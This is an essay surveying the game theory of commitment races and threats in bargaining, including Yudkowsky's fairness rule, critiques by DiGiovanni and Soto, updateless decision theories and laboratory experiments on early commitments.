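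If Bob yields, Ann demands d in both cases and he gets 10 − d. If he refuses all unfair demands, he gets $5 when she has predicted him and nothing when she hasn't, for an average of 5v. If he follows Yudkowsky's rule, he also gets $5 when she has predicted him, and averages 5(10 − d)/d when she hasn't. Ignoring the small margin, these payoffs give the following thresholds.

| Ann's larger demand | Refusing beats yielding if v is above | Yudkowsky's rule beats yielding if v is above |
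|---|---|---|
| $6 | 80% | 40% |
| $7 | 60% | 30% |
| $8 | 40% | 20% |
| $9 | 20% | 10% |

With Yudkowsky's rule, the threshold is the share of the money Ann would leave for Bob. He needs less confidence to resist a demand for $9 than a demand for $6, because he has less to lose. The rule is always at least as good for him as outright refusal. The advantage of outright refusal is its effect on demanders who judge responders as a group. All these figures assume that a clash costs Bob only the money he could have had by yielding.

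If v is zero, the late mover should yield. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, an essay defending the rule, led to a discussion of an opponent that behaves like a boulder rolling toward the agent. One participant said that agents following updateless or functional decision theory swerve if their readiness to swerve doesn't affect whether anyone throws boulders at them. They probably wouldn't regard the boulder as a threat. Likewise, nobody should turn down a field because it produces unfairly little grain.

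The case is different if someone built the machine that can only demand $9, because the builder may have chosen that design because people give in to such machines. Bob's policy could then have influenced the design. A participant in the same discussion argued that an agent that wants only to make others pay, and disables its own ability to back down, would have to be either another agent's tool or part of an unusually hostile natural environment.

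Taxes are a more ordinary test. A commenter on the essay doubted that a citizen could gain by sometimes refusing to pay, because the government is far stronger and almost everyone else pays, so it would crush the occasional refuser. Another added that the state has a reason to punish even someone who will never give in, as an example to others. A defender of the rule replied that a population of smarter people would overthrow a government that treated them unfairly. That may be so, but a single taxpayer has almost no influence on the demand, so v is close to zero for one person even if it would be large for everyone acting together.

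### Would good reasoners race at all?

Yudkowsky thought commitment races occur only between agents who, in some sense, "act like idiots" when they face an opponent who seems committed. If Bob follows the rule and Ann knows it, she has no reason to hurry, because demanding $9 earns her less than $5 however early she does it. Yudkowsky expected the correct version of this reasoning to apply to other games too.

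His confidence came partly from his earlier work. He had developed timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. He recommended the same doubt about any argument that whoever moves first in logical time must get $9, especially if the winner is the weaker reasoner.

Kokotajlo largely agreed. He had claimed only that best responders get caught in races, and an agent that follows Yudkowsky's rule isn't a best responder, because it sometimes turns down money it could have had. He worried that the AI systems people build might be best responders. Experts asked to define rationality usually offer a theory in which best responding is rational, and developers might build that theory in. A system might also pick up the habit from its surroundings while still immature. Or best responding might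 work so well in most situations that the system is already in a race by the time it could change.

He also saw reasons for optimism. An agent has a strong incentive to make extreme demands if it expects to meet many best responders, but less so if it expects resistance, because its demands would then mostly lead to damaging fights and others may join forces against it. People also have learned or inherited defenses against exploitation, and AI systems might acquire some of these. Finally, an agent that understands commitment races has a reason to stop being a best responder.

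Dai was less sure that a good solution exists, even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn this into a decision theory, even an informal one. He thought it was also plausible that clever agents would keep trying to win commitment races, or would mix racing with trade and cooperation.

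Yudkowsky replied that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to solve either. He had meant to describe properties a solution should have, not to derive one. *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims* also acknowledges that the argument for the rule relies on theorems nobody has proved yet.

Such a theory would have to supply the 5 in 5/d, the fair share. Two strangers dividing $10 have an obvious fair split, but in most negotiations people can reasonably disagree about what is fair, and rival standards can lead to open conflict. A critic of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* asked whether Bob should revise his standard if his deals often fall through. If he does, Ann may be able to exploit him by holding out. If he doesn't, the rule could be almost as wasteful as never giving way, at least in complicated negotiations. A defender answered that children learning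 from one another should adjust their standards, but that adults dealing with aliens probably should not, and certainly not toward a standard that treats the two sides differently.

### A demander who doesn't adapt

Yudkowsky's rule deters Ann only if she takes it into account. DiGiovanni, who researches conflict between AI systems, discusses the general version in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). He calls it the "Fair Policy": an agent makes a fair demand and rejects unfair demands more often the more unfair they are. He argues that this solves the problem only if almost all capable agents adopt it or if the other side can be trusted to best-respond, and he finds neither assumption plausible.

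Even agents with the same decision theory might not adopt the same policy. They could describe the situation differently, notice different evidence about each other, or use different shortcuts in their calculations. They are also unlikely to all discover a single best way to bargain, because what works best depends on whom an agent meets, and agents with different histories may learn different lessons.

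As for trusting the other side to best-respond, DiGiovanni points out that Bob himself doesn't do this. He refuses to adapt his policy to Ann's because he doesn't want her to exploit him, and she may refuse to adapt to his for the same reason. The problem remains if both agents are updateless. If each protects its bargaining position by ignoring the other's demand, they are again playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves, and each has a reason to go straight if it thinks the other is likely enough to swerve.

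The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma also has limits, because players in that game can usually agree on which outcome to aim for. DiGiovanni commented that they may disagree even there if they play through programs. One player could use a program to insist on a random arrangement that leaves the other only slightly better off than if both had defected.

DiGiovanni and Kokotajlo discussed whether an agent could protect itself by adopting a firm constraint against being exploited. DiGiovanni objected that this would deter only agents that best-respond to the constraint. Others might have adopted the opposite constraint, never to settle for a fair share, because they too feared losing bargaining power. Kokotajlo replied that exploitation must benefit the exploiter, so an agent that never gives in to threats can be hurt but not exploited. DiGiovanni accepted this. Bob can always make an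 unfair demand unprofitable, but he can't guarantee himself $5.

The same disagreement came up in April 2026, in the discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which DiGiovanni wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk. A reader argued that smart agents with a suitable decision theory would easily solve the problem by using the rule. DiGiovanni agreed that it would be irrational for Ann to threaten someone she knew followed the rule, but answered that she may have committed earlier, when she expected Bob to follow some other policy.

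Suppose Ann believes that 70 percent of responders yield and the rest refuse. She expects demanding $9 to earn her $6.30 on average, compared with $5 for an even split, so she commits to the $9 demand. If she meets Bob, who follows the rule, she will do worse than she hoped, but she made no obvious mistake and can no longer change her demand. Bob's policy did not deter her, and it costs him 44 cents on average.

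DiGiovanni doesn't expect extreme demands to be normal. More agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, so a fair demand is safer. He suspects that only an agent with unusual values, which leave it little to lose from a fight, would make an extreme demand. He also thinks that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he objects to how confidently others assume this.

A critic of DiGiovanni's 2023 essay suggested that agents with better decision theories would end up with more resources and so become more common. DiGiovanni replied that a disposition to refuse benefits an agent only if others can see it and adjust, so it doesn't help against someone who has committed without observing the agent. The critic answered that Bob might still have good reason to ask for no more than a fair share. He might have read Ann's code and found that she would refuse anything else,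 or he might know that most agents insist on fairness. DiGiovanni agreed that these possibilities were important, but they don't guarantee that all capable agents will make compatible demands.

### Punishing the other side's idea of fairness

Ann can also use the rule's logic against Bob, an objection Martín Soto made in a reply to Yudkowsky. She could find out what Bob considers fair and punish him more harshly the further his standard is from hers.

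For example, suppose Ann thinks $7 is a fair share for her. If Bob insists on an even split, she accepts with probability just under 3/5. Insisting on $5 then earns him just under $3 on average, while accepting her standard earns him $3, so his best response is to accept it. Ann's policy is the mirror image of Yudkowsky's rule, and she can defend it with the same argument, that it gives Bob no reason to ask for more than she considers fair.

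Soto described this as a trade-off. Bob should choose a policy that gives Ann good incentives if she is going to adapt to him, and adapt to her if she isn't. Bob has to decide which is more likely, and his answer may depend on beliefs he formed very early.

Yudkowsky denied that superintelligent agents would play the "ordinal game", in which each chooses a level of sophistication and the one with the higher level gets $9. He expected them to behave so that neither has a reason to try to be more sophisticated than the other. If he met an opponent foolish enough to play the ordinal game, he would refuse every offer below $9, and no level of sophistication the opponent chose could change his behavior.

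Soto accepted that an agent could be built this way but asked why most would be. The view that bargaining shouldn't reward sophistication is itself an idea of fairness, and other agents may not share it. An agent that thinks most others are simulating it and will best-respond has a reason to be stubborn. Soto also pointed out that refusing hurts the refuser. Bob loses the $1 he could have accepted, and he may have missed a chance to make an extreme demand of his own and have others give in.

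Soto is right that Yudkowsky's answer doesn't establish how most agents will behave, but Bob can follow the rule without knowing that. In the earlier calculation, resisting a demand for $9 is worthwhile if there is more than a 10 percent chance that Ann predicts Bob's policy and adapts to it. Soto's objection is stronger when the demand is modest or a clash would do serious damage.

### Parfit's threat-ignorer

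Parfit also thinks it can be rational to become someone who refuses, but he denies that this makes the refusal itself rational. He describes a "threat-ignorer", who never gives in to a threat, even if he expects to suffer for it. If people are transparent, a threat-fulfiller won't threaten such a person, because the threat would gain him nothing and he would then have to carry it out, even though doing so would hurt him. Parfit thinks each person in a transparent world would probably do best to ignore threats and keep promises.

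Parfit continues his desert island story. The victim becomes a threat-ignorer, which ends his slavery. But one day the man with the bomb forgets that the victim now ignores threats. He sees that the victim has picked a coconut, and threatens to blow them both up unless the victim hands it over. The victim refuses, and the bomb kills them both.

Parfit says that it was rational for the victim to become a threat-ignorer, and even to make himself believe that ignoring threats is always rational, because the probable benefit was large and the risk was small. But he thinks the refusal itself was irrational, because the victim knew that it would be disastrous for him and better for no one. Parfit therefore rejects the principle that if it is rational to make yourself believe that an act is rational, then the act is rational. A belief can be useful without being true. Believing in a flat Earth might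 count as rational under a false theory of rationality, but that would be no evidence that the Earth is flat.

An updateless agent would judge the refusal as part of a policy. The policy ended the victim's slavery but carried a small risk that the other man would forget. Refusing to hand over the coconut is like paying the predictor $100 after the coin lands heads, a loss the agent accepts because its policy does well on average. Parfit's view implies that a victim who could still choose freely at that moment should hand over the coconut. But if the other man could foresee this, he would have kept making threats, so the victim has to change his beliefs in advance.

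A threat-ignorer also refuses more often than deterrence requires. Suppose the explosion would be 1,000 times as bad for the man with the bomb as the coconut would be good for him. If the victim refuses slightly more than one time in 1,001, the man with the bomb can expect to lose by making the threat. The victim could hand over the coconut the rest of the time, and would almost certainly survive the other man's lapse of memory. He would have to refuse more often to deter the other man from using a threat to enslave him again, because the other man would have more to gain.

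## How people respond to early commitments in experiments

In laboratory bargaining, people who can commit first usually ask for about half the money, and people who face a larger demand often refuse it. A visible commitment raises the committer's share, but by much less than it would against a best responder. Most of the experiments below paid students small sums over many rounds and changed their partners between rounds, so the students had little chance to build reputations.

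### When the responder can commit

The most direct test is Chlaß and Miettinen's *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025), in which 288 students in Jena, Germany, worked in pairs to divide €12 in whole euros. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer still got €2 and the responder got nothing, so only €10 was at stake. Each student kept the same role for 16 rounds and never met the same partner twice.

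One group played an ordinary Ultimatum Game. In the second, the responder announced a binding minimum, which the proposer saw before making an offer. In the third, both players announced binding minimums at the same time, and the proposer then made an offer within those limits.

If everyone cares only about money, a responder who can commit should take the entire €10, as theory predicts for a responder whose minimum is known. The prediction is the same when both players can commit, as long as the proposer is at least slightly unsure what the responder will announce. She can wait and match her offer to his minimum, so making a commitment of her own can only hurt her.

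The table compares these predictions with estimates for the last round, when the players had the most experience. The failure rates follow from the estimated payoffs, since each failed deal destroys €10.

| Who could commit | Predicted: proposer, responder | Observed: proposer, responder | Deals that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €12, €0 | €5.90, €3.70 | About 25% |
| Responder only | €2, €10 | €5.70, €5.90 | About 5% |
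| Both | €2, €10 | €6.00, €5.90 | Almost none |

No responder committed to €10, and the most common commitment was €6. When both players could commit, nearly all eventually asked for €5 or €6, including the proposers, who had no reason to commit.

The responder gained about €2.20 from being able to commit, while the proposer lost only about 20 cents. Nearly all of the responder's gain came from deals that would otherwise have failed, whereas in theory an early committer's gain comes out of the other player's share.

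Chlaß and Miettinen conclude that responders used their power less aggressively than proposers did in the Ultimatum Game, where seven proposers demanded €10 or more. This depends partly on how one measures aggression. If we count only what a player demands beyond what she would get without a deal, responders asked for slightly more than proposers did, though still far less than the full €10 at stake. A responder who commits to €6 demands €6 of that €10. The average Ultimatum Game proposer demanded about €7.20, which is €5.20 more than the €2 she already had.

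Proposers did accept some commitments to more than half the money. When only responders could commit, about a fifth of them were asking for €7 or more by the end, but only about 5 percent of deals failed, so proposers must have accepted most of these larger commitments. If proposers always accept a commitment to €6, a commitment to €7 earns more on average only if they accept it more than six times in seven. If all the failures came from the larger commitments, proposers accepted those only about three times in four.

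One explanation is that people punish a player who takes away their chance of an equal share. In a simple model, a player who resents the other's move subtracts two-thirds of the other's money from the value of their own. A proposer who faces a commitment to €7 then values a deal at 5 − (2/3 × 7), or about 0.33, and refusal at 2, so she refuses. She accepts a commitment to €6 because it gives her nothing to resent. The model also predicts that Ultimatum Game responders will accept €4 but nothing less, which is close to the average minimum they set. However, it wrongly implies that every proposer would refuse a commitment to €7.

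When both players could commit, they needed practice to reach near-perfect agreement. The same estimates imply that roughly a third of those deals failed in the first round, and agents in a commitment race may get only one attempt.

### Choosing not to see a demand

A second mover who expects to be exploited might refuse to look at the first mover's demand. In *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, Poulsen (2007) gave students in Copenhagen this option. The 254 participants played 15 rounds of the demand game for 100 points, worth about $3.60. One player named a demand first, and then the other named one.

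In the main version, the second mover decided beforehand whether to see the first mover's demand, and the first mover learned of this decision. In theory, a second mover who chooses to look gets almost nothing. Choosing not to look makes it an ordinary demand game, where an even split is the natural outcome, so the second mover should do that.

More than 60 percent of second movers chose to look in the first round, but fewer than 15 percent did by the end. The table averages results over all rounds, including those from versions in which the second mover always looked or decided in secret whether to look.

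| Second mover | First mover's demand | First mover earned | Second mover earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly declined to look | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Openly chose to look | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| Always looked | 60.2 | 48.9 | 34.6 |
| Secretly declined to look | 59.9 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| Secretly chose to look | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.7 |

Second movers who declined to see the first mover's demand earned about 15 points more than those who looked, but only when the first mover knew they had declined. When the choice was secret, first movers still demanded about 60, second movers who hadn't looked asked for about 49, and many pairs' demands clashed. This supports Kokotajlo's view that refusing to look works like a commitment, because its value depends on how the other side responds.

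First movers earned about 46 points whether or not the second mover openly chose to look at their demand. They demanded more from those who looked, but 24 percent of these encounters ended in a clash, compared with 7 percent when the second mover had openly declined to look. Many second movers who saw a large demand asked for more than the remainder, which left both players with nothing.

Poulsen thinks the students were in the habit of treating information as useful, which it usually is, and had to unlearn it. In the secret version, where looking was better, most of them looked from the start. The argument for commitment races depends on agents noticing the advantage of ignorance quickly enough to race for it, but these students took most of the session to notice it.

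Proposers can also refuse to look at a responder's minimum. Poulsen and Jonathan Tan tested this in 2006, in an Ultimatum Game where the responder set a binding minimum while the proposer decided whether to see it. Many proposers chose not to see it and offered half. Many of those who looked refused to hand over most of the money, even when the responder had set the highest possible minimum. Responders asked for more when proposers could look than when they couldn't, but the increase was much smaller than theory predicts.

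Hiring a delegate is another way to commit. In a 2001 experiment by Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy, which Poulsen describes, the responder hired someone to bargain for them and showed the proposer how much the delegate would earn from each outcome. Responders could have given their delegates a reason to reject everything but the largest possible share by promising to pay only for that share, but none did. Delegates still raised the responders' average share from 39 to 49 percent and lowered the proposers' from 49 to 39 percent.

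Proposers also gained from hiring delegates, although in theory delegates should not help them. In this experiment, a responder who rejected an offer also left the delegate unpaid. Fershtman and Gneezy concluded that the delegate served as a kind of hostage, which made responders more willing to accept low offers.

People concede more to a credible threat than to an empty one. In a 2024 experiment by Chen, Wang and Zong, responders chose a minimum offer and a penalty they would pay for accepting less. Proposers saw both numbers and conceded more when the penalty was large enough to make backing down unprofitable. Proposers could also commit. According to Chlaß and Miettinen's summary of the experiment, responders committed in much the same way whether or not they had learned of the proposer's commitment, whereas a player choosing the best response would have adjusted to it.

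### How much depends on being seen

In real bargaining, the second mover may have only some chance of learning what the first mover has done. Fischer, Güth and colleagues (2006), in *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining*, varied this chance while keeping the order in which the players moved in time the same. Sixty participants in Berlin, mostly economics and business students, played 60 rounds, each over 100 points worth €0.50 in total. The first mover named a demand, which the second mover saw with a probability w that both players knew. A second mover who saw the demand could accept or reject it, and one who didn't named a demand of their own.

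Every exact split is an equilibrium when the second mover might not see the demand. Fischer and colleagues choose among these equilibria by risk dominance, which favors the one that is safer when players are unsure which one the other expects. It predicts that the first mover will demand 100/(2 − w) points, where w is the probability that the second mover sees the demand. The predicted demand is 50 points if the second mover never sees it and 100 if the second mover always does.

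| Chance that the second mover sees the demand | Predicted first demand | Average first demand | Average demand by second movers who couldn't see | Clashes when they couldn't see | Rejections when they could |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.6 | 50.3 | 49.5 | 7% | 0% |
| 30% | 58.8 | 50.5 | 49.0 | 5% | 1% |
| 70% | 76.9 | 55.7 | 47.8 | 38% | 11% |
| 90% | 90.9 | 58.6 | 44.9 | 43% | 22% |

First movers asked for more when the other player was more likely to see their demand, as predicted. But their average demand rose by only about 8 points between the lowest and highest probabilities, compared with a predicted 38.

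Second movers who couldn't see the first mover's demand conceded little. When the chance of seeing it was 90 percent, they knew that the first mover had expected it to be seen and had probably asked for more than half. In theory they should have settled for 9 points, but they asked for 45 on average, and the two demands clashed in 43 percent of these encounters.

The first movers' demands fell over the session, especially at the higher probabilities. The share of first movers who typically asked for half at every probability rose from a fifth in the first 20 rounds to 43 percent in the last 20. With practice, the students who moved first exploited their position less, because the second movers kept turning down large demands.

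### Moving first without being seen

If only the order of information matters, moving earlier by the clock should make no difference when nobody sees the move. *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form* (Rapoport, 1997) tested this in three games where players knew the order of moves but not what earlier players had done.

In the game most like bargaining, groups of five students in Haifa requested points from a common pool one after another, without seeing the previous requests. If their requests added up to more than the pool, nobody got anything. When everyone knew that the pool held 500 points, the first player asked for 95 on average and the last for 85, a difference that was not statistically significant. In an earlier experiment with the same procedure, except that players could see the previous requests, the first player asked for 157 and the last for 71.

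Clock order had more influence when the pool could hold anything from 0 to 1,000 points. The first player asked for 182 on average and the last for 121, even though no one saw earlier requests. When players could see earlier requests, the averages were 205 and 125. Because players didn't know the size of the pool, they had no obvious fair share, and some seem to have used the order of play to decide how much to ask for.

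Another of the games had several equilibria that favored different players, as Chicken does. Students at Baylor University played in groups of three. Each chose one of three options, and they earned money only if all three chose the same one. Each option paid $10 to one player, $6 to another and $2 to the third. Players picked the option that paid the first mover most in 63 percent of their choices, compared with the 33 percent that Rapoport expected if they ignored the order of moves. Between 39 and 58 percent of the students used the order on most or all rounds, depending on how strictly one counts.

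The order of play seems to work as a focal point here, since the players all know it and want to match each other. Two drivers in Chicken could likewise use the order in which they started to coordinate.

Another explanation is "virtual observability", in which later players act as if they could see the earlier move, and earlier players expect them to. In *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and “Weak Link” Coordination Games*, Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004) found that timing had a small effect on play in the Ultimatum Game even when the later player couldn't see the earlier move.

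They found a similar effect in the weak-link game, in which each member of a group chooses an effort level from 1 to 7. Everyone earns more when the group's lowest effort is higher, but a player who exceeds that level wastes money. All the players therefore want everyone to choose 7, so moving first can't single out one player's favorite equilibrium. This means the focal-point explanation can't account for an effect of timing in this game, although virtual observability could.

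Li (2007), in *Are there timing effects in coordination game experiments?*, doubts that timing explains the result in the weak-link game. When the same people played together throughout and saw the results of each round, announcing an order of moves raised average effort by about one level, as it had in the original experiment. But labelling the players "first", "second" and "last" raised effort just as much when they all moved at the same time. The first player was the same person in every round, and so could choose a high level in one round to encourage the others in the next.

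With new groups in every round, average effort in the ordered game fell from 3.3 to about 1.2. This comparison is weak because only nine people took part and Li had no matching group that moved simultaneously. A simpler two-player game with 42 students provides better evidence. Players chose the riskier option, which paid more if both chose it, 21 percent of the time when they moved in order and 23 percent when they moved simultaneously.

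Poulsen also found that clock order had little effect in bargaining. Second movers secretly decided whether to look at the first mover's demand. First movers demanded 59.9 points on average when that decision came before their demand and 59.5 when it came after. Early in the session, second movers were somewhat less likely to look if they had to decide before the demand was made, but this difference disappeared by about the ninth round.

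When people divide a known sum, whether the other side sees a commitment matters much more than how early it was made. This agrees with the claim that bargaining power depends on which decision the other side takes as given. The order of moves in clock time matters more when players need a way to choose among several equilibria or have no obvious share to ask for.

### Students and agents that predict each other

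The students could not read each other's reasoning and knew at most how people in general behave, so refusing a large demand did not earn anyone a better offer in that round. People's general readiness to refuse still protected everyone. When second movers in Copenhagen always saw the demand, first movers demanded 60 points on average, and 84 percent of encounters ended in agreement. First movers earned an average of 49 points, about the same as in an even split.

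This is close to the result of Yudkowsky's rule, which is to accept with probability just under 5/d. The students were slightly too lenient, since first movers still earned more by demanding 60 than by demanding 50. A first mover that could predict which students would give in would earn even more.

Participants may also refuse for different reasons than an agent that wants only money. A student who turns down €4 because the other player would get €8 may be satisfied with the result. The refusals are therefore good evidence that extreme demands are risky against people, but not that refusing is the best policy for an agent that doesn't care about fairness.

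The experimenters also made commitment unusually easy. In Jena and Copenhagen, the software enforced it at no cost and nobody could back out. Outside the laboratory, people have to find a way to bind themselves and convince the other side that they have done so. Poulsen left out this step to see whether people would use a commitment that was already available. If participants had to create their own means of commitment, they would probably commit less often and take longer to learn how.

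Finally, an even split is an obvious standard when strangers divide money that neither has earned. Rapoport cites Ultimatum Game and related experiments by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues that suggest people may divide money less equally when they have earned their positions, for example by doing well on a quiz.

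## How long to think before committing

Thinking longer helps an agent choose a better commitment, but it also makes the agent more likely to find out what others have committed to. If the agent is a best responder, it will then give in. An agent that stops thinking early avoids this risk, but must follow a policy it chose in ignorance.

Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing a sum that Ann thinks is equally likely to be $10 or $6. She expects Bob to take whatever her demand leaves. If she commits now, her best demand is $5, which leaves him at least a dollar. A demand for $9 would fail half the time and earn her $4.50 on average. If she learns the sum before committing, she can demand $9 of $10 or $5 of $6, for an average of $7.

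While finding out, however, Ann may also work out what Bob plans to demand. If he foresees this and knows that she will give in, he demands all but a dollar, and she gets $1. If h is the chance of this, thinking longer earns her 7 − 6h dollars on average. That is more than $5 only if h is below one third.

Ann doesn't have to observe Bob to run this risk. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, points out that guessing what another agent will do amounts to a very rough simulation of it. Even thinking about the basic incentives in a game can reveal something about the other side's strategy. An agent that notices this may decide to commit at once. (An agent with little computing power stops early whether it wants to or not.)

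Stopping early also makes a commitment easier for others to predict. A commenter on *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* notes that if an agent fixes its policy early in logical time, even predictors with little computing power will know that policy. Ann might choose a better demand after a year of thought, but Bob can't adapt to it if he can't work out what it will be.

### One prior for every encounter

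An ordinary commitment covers one situation, such as this negotiation with Bob. An updateless agent follows a policy, which specifies what to do in every situation that could arise. In the Ultimatum Game, a responder can receive eleven different whole-dollar offers out of $10, so even a policy for that one game must specify eleven responses. A policy for life specifies a response to every threat and offer the agent may ever receive. The agent makes all these commitments at once, by choosing the policy with the highest average payoff according to its prior at that moment. What it learns later doesn't change the probabilities it uses to judge policies.

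The result can depend heavily on the prior. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing $10, and Ann can either insist on $9 or accept $1 if Bob demands $9. Bob may be a best responder, who predicts her policy and gives in if she would insist, but demands $9 if she would accept $1. Or he may be a committed demander, who asks for $9 whatever her policy is.

| Ann's policy | Bob is a best responder | Bob is a committed demander | Average if she is 90% sure he is a best responder | Average if she is 90% sure he is a committed demander |
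|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insist on $9 | $9 | $0 | $8.10 | $0.90 |
| Accept $1 | $1 | $1 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

If Ann is 90 percent sure that Bob is a best responder, she commits to demanding $9. If she is 90 percent sure that he is a committed demander, she commits to accepting $1. She switches policies when her probability that he is a best responder is 1/9, or about 11 percent.

Each policy then applies regardless of the opponent. A confident Ann who meets a committed demander gets nothing, even if she can see that he won't back down and that she could get $1 by accepting his demand. A pessimistic Ann who meets a best responder gets $1, although she could have had $9 if she had committed to demanding it. If two confident agents meet, both demand $9 and neither gets anything.

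Ann's prior also affects how long she wants to think. Suppose she can investigate Bob before committing. If this goes well, she learns which kind of agent he is, and gets $9 from a best responder or $1 from a committed demander. But with probability h, a best responder foresees that she will adapt to what she finds, so he commits to $9 and she gets $1. If she thinks Bob is a best responder with probability p, and p is above 1/9, investigating is worthwhile only if h is below (1 − p)/(8p).

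| Ann's probability that Bob is a best responder | Largest risk at which investigating him is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | Any |

The more Ann expects others to give in, the less risk she will take to learn about them. The agents most likely to clash therefore have the strongest reason to stop thinking.

Soto compares such a commitment to a risky bet on one's prior. Gamblers who always maximize their expected winnings tend to go broke sooner than those who limit their stakes, and agents that commit aggressively may also not last long. But agents that always adapt may lose most of their resources to agents that exploit them. Soto leaves open which effect is stronger.

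### Choosing when to stop

In Dai's 2009 prisoner's dilemma, the stronger agent did badly because it had no control over how much it computed. In January 2011, he tried to give agents that control with UDT2, a successor to his updateless decision theory. He proposed it in a message that he later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. An agent using UDT2 chooses both what program to turn itself into and how long to think first. It periodically interrupts its reasoning to consider which program it would be best to become now, and one option is to keep thinking and reconsider later.

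In Dai's example, another prisoner's dilemma, one agent has vastly more computing power than the other. The weaker agent turns itself into a program that simulates both original agents and cooperates only if both turn into that same program within a time limit. If the stronger agent works out that this has happened, it can also work out that the program will defect unless the stronger agent turns into it too. The stronger agent therefore does so, and both cooperate.

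Dai had not worked out a precise version of UDT2, and when he reposted the message he said he wasn't very happy with it. UDT2 also seems less useful for dividing money than for the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents are content to become the same program, but in the demand game, each would rather become one that insists on $9.

abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, describes a method that is easier to define. It relies on logical induction, whose estimates improve with more computing time. If the agent has time n to think, it first thinks for a much shorter time f(n). For example, f(n) could be log n, which is about 14 when n is a million. It then chooses a policy for using whatever it will know later. Finally, it thinks for the full time and does what the policy prescribes.

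An agent can solve Agent Simulates Predictor, the version of Newcomb's problem in which it can eventually compute the prediction, by choosing its policy so early that the predictor can reproduce the choice. At that point, the agent can't yet compute the prediction, and it expects the closed box to contain the money only if its policy is to take that box alone. It therefore settles on that policy before it can compute the prediction.

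abramdemski nevertheless calls the method a "dirty trick", because it works only if f is well chosen and gives no guidance on choosing it. If the agent stops too late, it may already know the things it would have been better off ignoring. If it stops too early, it has to choose a policy while it still takes absurd possibilities seriously. The policy is also locked in, so the agent can't go on thinking about which policy to follow unless the policy happens to allow this.

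The method also fails a test called Troll Bridge. An agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge. But the agent sometimes tries an action at random to learn what happens, and if it crosses for that reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to 0. It would then cross only as an experiment, so crossing would lead to 0. The agent can follow this argument, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing leads to 0, and it never crosses on purpose. Choosing a smaller f only delays this. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, was not convinced by the argument, which Demski had only sketched.

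Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for such problems at the very beginning and settle them immediately. Demski answered that the agent's beliefs would be too poor at that point for it to recognize them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, later suggested adding a stage in which the agent first thinks very briefly about how to use its short period of thought. Soto replied that more stages better protect the agent against learning the wrong things, but also give more influence to the earliest and silliest stage. Soto thinks no general solution exists, because an agent can know exactly what to ignore only if it has already thought about it for a long time or was lucky in its prior.

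Dai doubts that a good solution exists even in theory, and says that others who have worked on the problem got stuck at roughly the same place he did. He thinks UDT2 might fit a world in which agents keep racing, though it may be far from the cleverest approach.

Kokotajlo agrees that there may be no simple decision theory that does well when many different agents learn about each other and make commitments. He thinks most people might do better than the best simple theory. He therefore suggests studying other ways to make decisions, such as asking what a very wise person with excellent tools would do. This may be good advice for designing an agent, but it doesn't determine when that person should stop thinking.

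### Committing in retrospect

A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay argued that an updateless agent doesn't need to commit early. When someone threatens it, the agent can ask what it would have committed to if it had foreseen the situation with its current intelligence, and then do that. It needs to work this out only for the situation it is in. If this is right, Ann can think for as long as she likes and still act as if she had committed first.

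Yudkowsky replied to Soto that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it can always respond to what it learns in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed that such an agent can learn freely. The hard question is whether its actions should depend on what it learns. The answer depends on the agent's prior, as it does for the confident and pessimistic versions of Ann.

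Kokotajlo replied to the commenter that it is unclear what knowledge the agent should remove when it imagines deciding earlier. Its current intelligence includes much that it has learned, such as how common threats are. If it keeps too much of this knowledge, it concludes that it would have committed to giving in, and others can exploit it. If it removes too much, it may follow a policy it now has good reason to think is foolish.

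For example, suppose Ann has learned that 95 percent of the agents she meets are committed demanders. If she keeps that knowledge, she concludes that she would have committed to accepting $1. If she removes it and goes back to thinking that half are best responders, she concludes that she would have insisted on $9. Whether she should remove it depends on why so many agents committed to demanding $9. If they would have done so whatever agents like Ann did, she should keep the knowledge and accept $1. But if they did so because agents like her give in, keeping it helps them exploit her.

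The commenter suggested picturing the agent's life as a tree that branches wherever an observation or decision could have gone differently. Ideally, the agent would judge its current choice by its effects across the entire tree. To do this, it needs probabilities for the branches, which come from its prior. The commenter admitted that the calculation is too much work in practice, but thought this mattered little because raw power is usually worth more than an advantage in bargaining.

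Another proposal, from a commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, is that agents should update on the results of their calculations but not on what they observe. They would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, which would end the race. But if Ann calculates that Bob will demand $9, she treats this as settled and accepts $1. The commenter accepted that the rule would give up some value. Soto replied that an agent might not want to follow it unless it was confident that others would too.

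### Revising the prior

An agent may commit before it has thought of some important possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) illustrates this with a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor. Alice loses nothing if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, 1 if she swerves and it goes straight, and 10 if they crash. She sees what the predictor does before she moves, but it has already predicted her policy.

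Alice first assumes that the predictor will choose its best response. She therefore commits to going straight whatever she sees, expecting the predictor to foresee this and swerve. But the predictor goes straight, and she considers for the first time that it may be "crazy", here meaning that it goes straight whatever her policy is.

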